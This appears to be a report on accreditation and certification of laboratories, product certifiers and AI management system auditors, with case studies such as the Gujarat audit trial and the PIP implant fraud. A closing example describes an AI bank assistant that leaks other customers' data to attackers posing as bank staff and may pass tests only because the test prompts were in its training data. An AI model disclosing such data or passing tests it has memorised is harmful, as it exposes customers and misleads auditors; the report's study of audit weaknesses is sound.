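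A buyer can therefore take an accredited certificate to mean that a competent team sampled the management system, that no major nonconformity remained open when the body granted the certificate, and that people outside the team agreed with the result. The buyer should also read the scope, because a certificate for the kettle factories covers the design office only if the scope includes it.

The auditors must determine whether the system can ensure that the maker meets its legal obligations, but the standard adds that the audit is not a legal compliance audit. They might check that someone at the factory keeps track of product safety law and acts on changes, but they don't certify that the maker has obeyed it.

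The accreditation field is considering whether to expand into legal compliance audits, assurance of companies' disclosures, and ratings, according to *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026), a briefing by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA). Some people in the field want to expand because they fear that law and accounting firms will otherwise sideline certification bodies. Others worry that careless entry into such high-risk work could damage trust in the existing schemes. The briefing suggests that if legal penalties depended on an audit, auditors might need official registration and a common code of ethics.

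### Certifying a product

ISO/IEC 17065 covers the certification of products, processes and services. It specifies much less than ISO/IEC 17021-1 because the certification scheme supplies the details. A scheme for kettles would identify the safety standard, the tests, the number of samples and the follow-up. The certifier may write the scheme itself or use one owned by another body, such as a government or a trade association.

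When the kettle maker applies, the certifier must first confirm that it can do the work. If it has never certified such a product, it must make sure it has the competence and record why it accepted the job. If it lacks any competence it needs, it must decline.

Next, the certifier evaluates the kettle by gathering evidence that it meets the requirements. The certifier must tell the maker about every nonconformity and, if the maker wants to continue, explain what further evaluation is needed. Someone who took no part in the evaluation then reviews all the results. Whoever decides whether to certify the kettle must also have taken no part in the evaluation, but may be the same person as the reviewer.

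A product certifier may issue the certificate only once the product fulfils the certification requirements. If a kettle's handle fails a 50 °C limit under the decision rule, the manufacturer's promise to fit a thicker grip later isn't enough. In this respect a product certificate is stricter than a management system certificate, which a company can obtain while it still has minor nonconformities if it has a plan to correct them.

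### Whose tests does the certifier rely on?

A product certifier can use laboratory tests, inspections and management system audits done by others. Under ISO/IEC 17065, testing must meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, inspection those of ISO/IEC 17020, and management system auditing those of ISO/IEC 17021. The same requirements apply when the certifier uses its own staff.

Under ISO/IEC 17065, these people must meet the requirements but need not be accredited. A scheme can require accredited laboratories; otherwise, the certifier has to satisfy itself that the laboratory is good enough. Some activities also fit none of the three standards well. For these, ANAB, another American accreditation body, tells certifiers to choose the "best fit" and decide which of that standard's requirements apply. This leaves a lot to the certifier's judgement when the kind of evaluation is new.

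European Accreditation (2019) concludes that a certifier may outsource any of its certification activities except the decision. It also cites an IAF ruling that a body can hold accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065 even if it carries out only the review and the decision. The certifier remains responsible for what its contractors do, must keep a list of approved contractors, and must tell the client about them in advance so that the client can object. It must also take responsibility for any test results it uses from before the application.

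ISO/IEC 17065 allows a certifier to use the client's own laboratory. Its impartiality rules for evaluation staff still apply, and the certifier must manage the work so that the results can be trusted and keep records that justify that trust. A body certifying a kettle, for example, might send an engineer to watch the boiling tests or have a second laboratory repeat a few of them. In its comparison of the standards, ISO confirms that the evaluation behind a product certificate can be first-party or third-party work, while the audit behind a management system certificate is always third-party. A "certified" label on a kettle therefore means that an independent body made the certification decision, though the maker's own staff may have taken the measurements.

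### Scheme types, surveillance and marks

ISO/IEC 17067 describes the common types of product certification scheme. It gives guidelines, so scheme owners can combine the elements differently, and the draft uses the letter N for all other possibilities.

| Scheme type | What the certificate covers | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A kettle model, on the evidence of samples; not the kettles made afterwards | None |
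| 1b | One whole batch of kettles | None |
| 2 | Continuing production | Tests on kettles from the market |
| 3 | Continuing production | Tests on kettles from the factory, and assessment of production |
| 4 | Continuing production | Tests on kettles from the factory, the market or both, and assessment of production |
| 5 | Continuing production | As type 4, with management system audits in addition to or instead of the assessment of production |
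| 6 | A service or process | Management system audits, and assessment of the service or process |

Testing kettles from shops can reveal damage from transport or storage, but buying and testing them takes considerable resources, and customers may already own the product by the time a serious fault is found. Checks at the factory can catch the fault before the kettles leave, but they don't show what happens to them afterwards. Type 5 has become a familiar model for manufactured goods, and ISO/IEC TR 17026 (ISO, 2015) gives a worked example.

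Under type 1a, the certifier may let the maker cite the certificate when declaring that later kettles conform, but the certifier doesn't vouch for that declaration. A buyer who knows only that the certifier is accredited to ISO/IEC 17065 can't tell whether anyone will ever check the product again.

However, if the certifier allows the maker to keep printing the certification mark on kettles or their packaging, ISO/IEC 17065 requires periodic surveillance of the marked products, whatever else the scheme contains. This is sensible, because a shopper who sees the mark on a kettle will assume that it applies to that particular kettle.

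The maker must also tell the certifier without delay about changes that may affect conformity, such as a new plastic for the handle. The certifier then decides whether the change requires a new evaluation. If the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate, it must amend its public information and the permission to use the mark, so that nothing suggests the kettle is still certified. It must also tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid.

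### Revisions in 2026

Certification bodies still work to the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1. A revision soon seems unlikely. Singapore Standards' *SS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015(2024)* (2015) records that Singapore confirmed its national version without changes in 2024, and the revisions that JSA listed in July 2026 did not include the standard. A new edition of ISO 19011, the guidance that auditors use alongside ISO/IEC 17021-1, appeared on 27 May 2026. It includes advice on remote audits and on auditing "virtual locations", where people work together online.

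ISO/IEC 17065 dates from 2012 and is closer to replacement. ISO (2025) circulated a short draft amendment, and its members then voted to publish the result as a consolidated edition. CEN, the European standards committee, put the final draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), out for comment until 12 October 2026, and DIN (2026) took comments in Germany until 28 October.

The draft amendment makes modest changes. It aligns the vocabulary with ISO/IEC 17000, makes clearer that a scheme consists of rules and procedures, and replaces "preventive actions" in the certifier's own management system with a process for identifying risks and opportunities. It does not change the sequence of evaluation, review and decision, or the certifier's freedom to rely on tests done by others.

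ISO/IEC 17067 is changing more. The 2013 edition covers product certification, but its replacement, which ISO lists as a final draft in the approval phase, applies to conformity assessment schemes of every kind, including those that combine several methods. According to JSA, the group drafting ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to designing assessment schemes for AI systems, is using the new edition as a foundation.

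### Three documents for one AI developer

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that answers bank customers' questions. A laboratory tried 1,000 times to make version 3.1 reveal another customer's data and succeeded four times. A product certifier used that report, among other evidence, to certify version 3.1 against a standard that allows no more than ten leaks in 1,000 attempts. The certifier's scheme requires a new test every year. A third organisation certified the company's AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001. All three organisations hold the relevant accreditation.

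The product certificate is the most speculative of the three, although the European technical report *Artificial Intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024) already identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. Each document would give a bank grounds for a different conclusion.

| | Test report (ISO/IEC 17025) | Product certificate (ISO/IEC 17065) | Management system certificate (ISO/IEC 17021-1) |
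|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The copy of version 3.1 that the laboratory tested | Version 3.1 as a product | The company's policies, roles, processes and controls for AI, within the stated scope |
| Statement | Four leaks in 1,000 attempts with this method | Version 3.1 meets the listed requirements | The management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 |
| How long it holds | It describes the test period and normally has no expiry date | For the period that the scheme sets, unless the certifier suspends or withdraws it | Three years, unless the certification body suspends or withdraws it |
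| Who decides | An authorised member of the laboratory's staff approves the report; there is no certification decision | Someone at the certifier who took no part in the evaluation | Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit |
| Follow-up | None, unless somebody orders another test | A yearly test under this scheme; other schemes may require none | Surveillance audits in the first two years, then a recertification audit |
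| What a buyer may not infer | That version 3.2 would do as well, or that version 3.1 is safe in other respects | That the assistant meets requirements outside the standard, that an independent laboratory did all the testing, or that the certificate covers later versions | That any model or product passed a test, that the company obeys the law, or that the auditors found no faults |

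## How reliable are accredited laboratories and certification bodies in other industries?

Accreditation bodies examine how a laboratory works, and buyers hope that a well-run laboratory gets the right answers. Researchers can test this by sending the same material to accredited and unaccredited laboratories. Auditors are harder to check because management systems have no reference value, but economists in India compared auditors' pollution reports with fresh measurements at the same factories. Few such studies exist for a system this large, and their results are mixed.

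A bad outcome can occur because the laboratory or auditor is incompetent, because it has an incentive to get the answer wrong, or because the user assumes that a document based on sound work covers more than it does.

### The same sample in many laboratories

In a proficiency test, the organiser divides a batch of material into nearly identical samples, sends them to the participating laboratories and scores each result:

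z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the organiser assigns to the material, and σ is the standard deviation the organiser allows. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a score of 3 or above, or −3 or below, is unacceptable.

*Considerations on the efficacy of accreditation and laboratory performance*, a set of slides by Steel and Turner from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reviews seven studies of whether accreditation or similar oversight improves results. Six found little or no benefit. For example, King and colleagues examined four proficiency testing schemes in 1999 and found that accredited or certified laboratories did no better than the rest. The seventh study, Morris and Macey (2004), compared average scores for five measurements in 1997 and 2001 and found a strong benefit.

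However, averages can hide a difference in the worst results. In *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test*, Thompson, Mathieson and colleagues (2009) randomly selected 50 combinations of substance and material from the 2006 reports of a food-testing scheme that asks participants whether their method is accredited. According to Steel and Turner's summary, accreditation made no difference among ordinary results, but the proportion of outliers was about twice as high in the unaccredited group. A customer who sends one sample to one laboratory may care more about avoiding a wildly wrong answer than about a slightly better average.

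*Results of the joint IAEA/EEAE Intercomparison exercise on radioanalytical characterization of NORM* (Karfopoulos, Domingos et al., 2025) shows a similar pattern among 31 laboratories in 21 countries that measured natural radioactivity in phosphate ore and in phosphogypsum, a by-product of fertiliser production. Its figures show that accredited laboratories reported fewer unacceptable values but gave worse estimates of uncertainty. The paper doesn't emphasise this pattern and concludes that accreditation did not correlate with accuracy.

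| Share of results | Accredited | Not accredited |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphate ore: unacceptable value | 6% | 14% |
| Phosphogypsum: unacceptable value | 10% | 22% |
| Phosphate ore: acceptable estimate of uncertainty | 54% | 71% |
| Phosphogypsum: acceptable estimate of uncertainty | 55% | 64% |

The weak uncertainty estimates reflect poorly on accreditation, since ISO/IEC 17025 explicitly requires laboratories to evaluate uncertainty. Still, these are percentages of results, not laboratories, so a few bad laboratories can shift them a lot. One laboratory reported about 20 times the assigned value for uranium-238 in the ore. The organisers also derived the assigned values from the participants' results, so an error that most laboratories shared would go unnoticed.

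Some of the errors look like plain incompetence. Radium-226 and uranium-235 emit gamma rays of almost the same energy, and four laboratories reported roughly twice the assigned value for radium in the ore, probably because they attributed the whole signal to radium. One of them confirmed in a questionnaire that it had handled the data incorrectly. The assigned value was 539 becquerels per kilogram and σ was 93, so a result of 1,078 would score

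z = (1,078 − 539) / 93 ≈ 5.8

### Does self-selection explain the gap?

None of these researchers assigned accreditation at random. Well-run laboratories are probably more likely to apply for it and to get it, which would make accreditation look more effective than it is.

Other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction. Unaccredited laboratories that enter a proficiency test are likely to be better than those that avoid one. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests* covers two rounds of tests for mould toxins. About three quarters of the methods were accredited, and both accredited and unaccredited methods scored well. The paper suggests that many of the unaccredited laboratories already worked to similar standards, and that some may have been preparing to apply for accreditation. Bad laboratories may also disappear from the data. Westgard, a training site for healthcare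 laboratories, suggests that laboratories that fail proficiency tests are more likely to drop out and stop offering the service.

Accredited laboratories have to compare their results with other laboratories' through proficiency testing, and some of the benefit of accreditation may come from doing so. *External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing for HLA-B\*58:01 Allele in Shanghai* reports on laboratories that test for a gene variant. Accreditation made no significant difference to their results, but experience of proficiency testing did. All 13 laboratories with previous experience got the best score in the first round, compared with one of the four newcomers. Laboratories that failed and then corrected their procedures passed the later rounds. A study that compares only participants in proficiency tests can't detect this benefit, because the unaccredited laboratories receive it too.

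We therefore can't say how much of the gap in outliers is due to self-selection, and it could be all of it. The studies that found no gap may also have missed a benefit to laboratories that would never have entered a proficiency test voluntarily.

Accreditation bodies reply that proficiency tests were never meant to be used alone. IANZ's *Accreditation Programme*, from New Zealand's accreditation body, describes them as a complement to site visits by technical experts. A visit can cover sample handling, staff training and tests that have no proficiency scheme. Steel and Turner would still shift the emphasis of accreditation from management processes to measured performance. They also worry about assessors' incentives, because laboratories pay their accreditors, the community is small, and where accreditors compete, a laboratory that finds one too strict can go to another.

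### What do laboratory audits find?

*Meta‐audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections* (Wilson, Smye and Wallace, 2015) looked at 333 audits of a public health laboratory in Northern Ireland between 2000 and 2013. Most were internal audits, which ISO/IEC 17025 requires. Two scientists from outside the laboratory reviewed the records and judged whether each failure to comply with the standard could have affected results or service.

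Auditors found nothing to report in 143 audits. In another 170, they found only breaches that were unlikely to affect anyone, such as errors in document versions. In 17, they found problems that might have affected a result at some point, and two audits followed up faults that were already known.

The remaining audit concerned a computerised counter that gave incorrect bacterial counts in certain circumstances. Internal and external auditors had both looked at the counter and missed the error. The laboratory found it only because five proficiency samples fell outside the acceptable limits over ten months. It then identified and corrected the cause, and no patient or customer seems to have received a wrong result.

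Wilson and colleagues compare accreditation to a poor medical screening test, and estimate that it raised their costs by around a third. Their evidence doesn't fully support this criticism, because they studied only one apparently good laboratory and had no unaccredited laboratory to compare it with. Most of the breaches that could have affected results also came in the first two years, when staff had little experience of accreditation, so the laboratory may have learned from the early audits and then had fewer serious faults to find. The time spent on the other 170 audits is harder to justify, unless the prospect of an audit kept staff careful.

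### Manipulated data at Randox Testing Services

Expecting an audit might make careless staff more careful, but it also gives dishonest staff a chance to prepare. Randox Testing Services held UKAS accreditation and analysed samples for British police forces at its laboratory in Manchester. Much of its work concerned drug-driving. Since 2015, it has been an offence in England and Wales to drive with more than a specified amount of certain drugs in the blood, so a conviction can depend directly on a laboratory's figure.

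In January 2017 the company told Greater Manchester Police that someone might have manipulated data at the laboratory, and police arrested two men. The suspected manipulation involved quality-control data. Toxicologists run control samples of known concentration alongside case samples, and if the controls come out wrong, they can't rely on the rest of the batch. Altering the control data can therefore make a bad batch look valid.

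In November 2017 the policing minister, Nick Hurd, told Parliament that the authorities were treating all the company's toxicology tests from 2013 to 2017 as potentially unreliable. More than 10,000 criminal cases may have been affected. About three quarters involved traffic offences, and others involved violence, sexual offences and unexplained deaths. Prosecutors had already dropped about 50 drug-driving cases. Other laboratories had to retest stored samples where enough material remained.

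Between visits, assessors rely on a laboratory's quality-control data, so if staff falsify the data, the laboratory may look highly reliable when it isn't. Defenders of accreditation can fairly say that assessors aren't fraud investigators, and the records that ISO/IEC 17025 requires also help investigators trace suspect batches afterwards. Blind samples, sent as if they were ordinary casework, would offer better protection, because staff wouldn't know which results someone was going to check.

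### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Each heavily polluting factory hired and paid an auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards that the scheme had on paper. Every audit team had four members with relevant degrees, and the board recertified teams every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify any auditor who filed false reports.

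Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the board's agreement, the researchers ran a two-year trial at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements ("back-checks"). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

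Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely indicated compliance. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

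In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. Better auditors choosing to join the new scheme therefore can't explain the result. These firms knew how to measure pollution, and they reported more of it when factories no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their work.

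The factories also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new scheme. The reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The proportion of readings within the limits hardly changed.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that each part depends on the others. For example, a higher fee without back-checks might only increase a dishonest auditor's profit.

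Certification bodies might object that Gujarat's auditors worked under little supervision, whereas accreditors visit certification bodies and witness their audits. A large certification body also has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in markets with only a few big firms, but they doubt it is enough. They cite Strobl and Xia, who compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

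Gujarat's board approved a reform based on the trial in 2012 and implemented it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns the auditors (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*), so neither the factory nor an official can choose a friendly one. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) included random assignment in new national rules but left audit fees to later guidelines. *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (Mongabay India, 2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest that payment can create. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses proposals, based on similar concerns, to pay AI evaluators from a common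 fund.

### Who pays, and who does the audit

Audits of factories that supply large brands provide less rigorous but much broader evidence. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of the auditors had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

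These auditors weren't randomly assigned, so factories with few violations may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Even so, the findings on training and experience support the competence requirements in accreditation standards, and the finding on payment agrees with the Gujarat trial.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied audit systems in finance, health and other fields for *Outsider Oversight*, and likewise regard independent selection and payment of auditors as critical to effective audits. Governments seem to share some of this caution. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine audit regimes in high-risk American industries and found that public bodies did more of the work when potential harm was high and claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies help develop the audits, gather evidence and judge it. For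 radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and public bodies oversee the auditors. The study did not measure which arrangement worked better.

### Do certified companies perform better?

Companies with management system certificates often do somewhat better than those without. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

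*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their air pollution more than uncertified sites did, even after controlling for each site's past emissions and compliance record.

These results are encouraging, but ambitious companies may be more likely both to seek certificates and to improve anyway, and statistical matching can only partly correct for this. The studies also can't separate the effect of running a management system from the effect of having an outsider audit it. Finally, growth in a company's sales and employment doesn't show that its products are safer.

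### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the European CE mark. At the time, a manufacturer could obtain the mark by having an approved body assess its quality system, including the product's design documents. TÜV Rheinland, which Germany had designated to do this work, assessed PIP.

PIP's documents specified medical-grade silicone gel, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that the company had hidden the unapproved gel from the auditors. French regulators discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court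 convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

TÜV replied that PIP had deceived it and that its job had not included testing implants. A German patient argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong gel. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that bodies like TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to act if evidence suggested a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for makers of higher-risk devices.

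TÜV had assessed PIP's documents and procedures, but PIP wasn't following them. A patient who saw the CE mark could easily have assumed that someone independent had checked what was inside the implants. Better auditors might have caught the fraud, but so might a chemist testing a single implant from a hospital.

### Which failures can accreditation prevent?

Accreditation is best suited to preventing incompetence. An assessor who knows gamma spectrometry can ask how a laboratory separates radium from uranium and refuse to accredit the method if nobody can answer. The lower rate of outliers among accredited laboratories is consistent with this, although self-selection may explain part of it.

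Accreditation does less about bad incentives, because clients still choose and pay their laboratories and certification bodies. Defenders point out that an accredited body risks its whole business if it cheats. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat, but the pollution board barely reviewed their reports, so few had reason to fear it. An accreditation body can make the threat more credible with blind samples and surprise repeat audits. Usually only a government, a large buyer or the owner of a certification scheme can take the choice of auditor away from the client.

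Accreditation can't stop people from misreading a document, and may encourage it, because the mark makes a narrow statement look more authoritative. Accreditation bodies advise people to read the scope, which is reasonable for a company's purchasing department, but a patient choosing an implant is unlikely to do so. Rule-makers can protect patients better by requiring tests of the product itself.

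## Which rules should govern auditors of ISO/IEC 42001 management systems?

Auditors of AI management systems should work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and its AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006. The supplement is dated 7 July 2025 (IEC, 2025). It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025), so a certification body has to meet both.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 should govern these auditors because they examine how a company works, as TÜV Rheinland did at PIP. They ask who may approve a new model, read risk assessments and check whether staff dealt with complaints. ISO/IEC 17025 would fit badly because it is about getting measurements right, and these auditors take none. ISO/IEC 17065 would also fit badly, since no product gets a certificate. Accreditation bodies in Britain, the United States, Singapore and India already use ISO/IEC 17021-1 for this work, so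 the choice is not very controversial. It is less clear how much such an audit can reveal about an AI developer.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations that provide, develop or use AI. Both a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and the company that built the tool can therefore seek a certificate.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same outline as other ISO management system standards. Take the company from the earlier example, whose AI assistant answers bank customers' questions:

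| Clause | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out which laws, customers and other outside factors matter, and set the scope of the system |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks, decide how to treat them, assess the possible effects on people and society, and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
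| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at intervals and after significant changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure how the system is doing, audit it internally and have top management review it |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes |

Annex A then lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers, information for users and the life cycle of an AI system. Control A.6.2.4, for example, calls for the company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI system, and by what criteria. It doesn't set thresholds, such as a maximum number of data leaks.

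The company decides which controls it needs to address its risks, compares them with Annex A, and records its choices in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding each control. A company that only uses AI bought from others might exclude several development controls. Companies can also add their own controls.

It also chooses the scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services, including Amazon Bedrock and Amazon Transcribe. Suprema, a South Korean company, has a certificate that covers the AI in two series of biometric devices and one software platform (Lagonsin, 2026, *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*).

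ISO/IEC 42006 limits this freedom by requiring the certification body to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The assistant's maker could presumably leave out an unrelated trading tool, but not the team that trains the assistant's model. If the maker rents the model from another developer, its risk assessment must cover that dependence, but the auditors wouldn't audit the other developer. This is a large gap in what certificates can cover, because many companies build on someone else's model.

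### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, follows ISO/IEC 17021-1 clause by clause and shows the additional requirements in red. Many of them concern auditors' competence.

Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, and must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years and with AI systems for at least one. Auditors must also complete 24 hours of training and have recent experience of at least ten audit days or three full audits of management systems. Everyone on the team must be able to apply knowledge of AI, but the members can divide the technical knowledge of the client's activities, so that one knows language models, for example, and another knows banking software. Together they must be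 able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

A year of experience is not much for judging how a leading developer tests its models for dangerous abilities. The certification body can add a technical expert to advise the auditors, but the expert may not act as an auditor. Team leaders must normally have gained their experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed in 2025, so a transitional rule accepts participation in three information security audits instead until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication. Until then, some team leaders may have little experience of auditing AI.

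People who review audit reports must meet the same criteria as auditors. Whoever makes the final decision can know less about AI, as long as someone else reviewed the report.

ISO/IEC 42006's impartiality rules apply the general ban on consultancy to AI. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or serve as their external data protection officer. It may not recommend specific solutions for their AI systems, so a firm that attacked a client's chatbot and suggested repairs would break the rule. It also may not carry out internal audits for clients, even if it calls them "assessments". It may not outsource audits, though it can hire individual auditors on contract. Its insurance must be in proportion to its clients' turnover.

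Audit time depends on how many people work on AI within the scope, and in what role. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from an American audit firm, reproduces part of the table in ISO/IEC 42006:

| People in AI roles | Producer (whole life cycle) | Developer or provider | User | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
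| 86–125 | 12 days | 8 days | 8 days | 16 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

These figures are in auditor days, so two auditors would finish a 12-day audit in six days. The headcount includes contractors, and the company converts part-time work on AI into full-time equivalents. Audit time grows much more slowly than the workforce. A producer with ten people gets half an auditor day per person, while one with 120 gets a tenth of a day. A narrower scope also reduces the headcount and makes the audit cheaper, which gives companies another reason to leave things out.

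Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the body concludes that it can't audit the system adequately without this information, the audit can't take place until the client arranges access. The rule is sensible, but it relies on the judgement of the certification body, which would lose a fee by refusing the audit.

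The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the assistant's maker can't put a certification mark on the assistant. The statement of applicability normally remains confidential unless the client releases it, so a bank that wants to know which controls the maker excluded will have to ask for a copy.

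### Which accreditation bodies offer it?

AWS described its 2024 ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as accredited, so accreditation for the standard began before ISO/IEC 42006 was ready. According to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025), the council would assess applicants against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the final draft of its supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, and switch to the published text when it came out.

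When the UK government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to completing a pilot run by UKAS, the British accreditation body, and 12 more had applications in progress. UKAS hired technical specialists and set up a committee to define good certification. Its assessors observed audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

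BSI, a large British certification body, finished first. On 17 November 2025 it announced accreditation from UKAS and from the Dutch accreditation body, RvA (BSI, 2025). On 10 March 2026 it reported accreditation from the American body ANAB (BSI, 2026), which had accredited the German certification body DQS two weeks earlier (DQS, 2026). Accounting firms are also entering the market. In July, O'Bannon (2026) reported that the American firm Aprio had been accredited.

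Other applicants have waited longer. In late September 2026, ANAB still listed four applications for ISO/IEC 42001, the oldest from March 2025. India's checklist dates from April 2026.

### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 does not prevent unaccredited firms from issuing certificates. Such a firm may follow ISO/IEC 42006 fully, but no accreditation body has checked its auditors, watched them work or confirmed that it refuses consultancy contracts, so customers must take its word. BSI warns of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has an interest in saying this because it sells accredited certificates, but the concern is reasonable in a market this new.

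An unaccredited certificate isn't necessarily bad. Accreditation bodies need to watch an applicant at work, so even a competent certification body has to carry out some audits before it is accredited. A firm with a long record in information security may be in this position, but customers have difficulty telling it apart from a firm that has never applied.

The accreditation must also cover ISO/IEC 42001 itself. UKAS's *IAF CertSearch* describes a database in which buyers can check whether a certificate is valid and whether its issuer is accredited for that standard. A missing entry proves little, however, because the German accreditation body DAkkS says in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not enforce the database's rules and that uploading certificates may even be inadmissible under accreditation law. It is safer to check the accreditation body's own directory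 as well, such as the public register kept by JAS-ANZ, which serves Australia and New Zealand.

The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is uncertain for similar reasons. LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group, puts Aventra among fewer than 400 certified organisations worldwide but gives no source. The ISO Survey is a better source for a count, but it covers only accredited certificates valid at the end of 2025. ISO/IEC 42001's share is certainly small. Of the more than 3.28 million certificates that Global ACI reports across all the standards in the survey, about 2.95 million are for the three most common standards, which cover quality, the environment and workplace safety.

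### Would an audit catch weak tests?

Suppose the assistant's maker has 100 people working on AI and counts as a producer. Its procedure requires the test team to try to make the assistant reveal another customer's data before each release. If more than 1% of attempts succeed, the release must wait. A manager signs the results. For version 3.1, the team ran 200 prompts and recorded no leaks.

The prompts are the weak part of a process that otherwise looks good on paper, with a policy, a limit, a trained team and a signature. They are two years old, and all of them are blunt requests such as "Show me another customer's balance", which the assistant refuses easily. It gives in far more often to someone who poses as a bank employee over several messages, but nobody has tested this. The old prompts are also in the data used to train version 3.1, so the assistant may simply have learned to refuse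 those 200 prompts.

The auditor has several chances to notice that something is wrong:

| Fault | Where she could see it | Relevant requirement | Would she catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team skipped the tests for an earlier release | Release records | ISO/IEC 42006, 9.3.2.2: the client follows its own procedures | Very probably, if she samples that release |
| 200 prompts are too few for a 1% limit | Test plan | ISO/IEC 42001, 9.1: methods that ensure valid results | Perhaps, if she knows some statistics |
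| The prompts ignore determined attackers | Risk assessment and the prompts themselves | ISO/IEC 42001, 8.3: verify that risk treatment is effective | Perhaps, if she reads the prompts |
| The prompts are in the training data | Training data | ISO/IEC 42001, 9.1 | Probably not |
| The assistant leaks data after release | Complaints and incident records | ISO/IEC 17021-1, 9.6.2.2: surveillance covers complaints | Probably, but only at the next visit |

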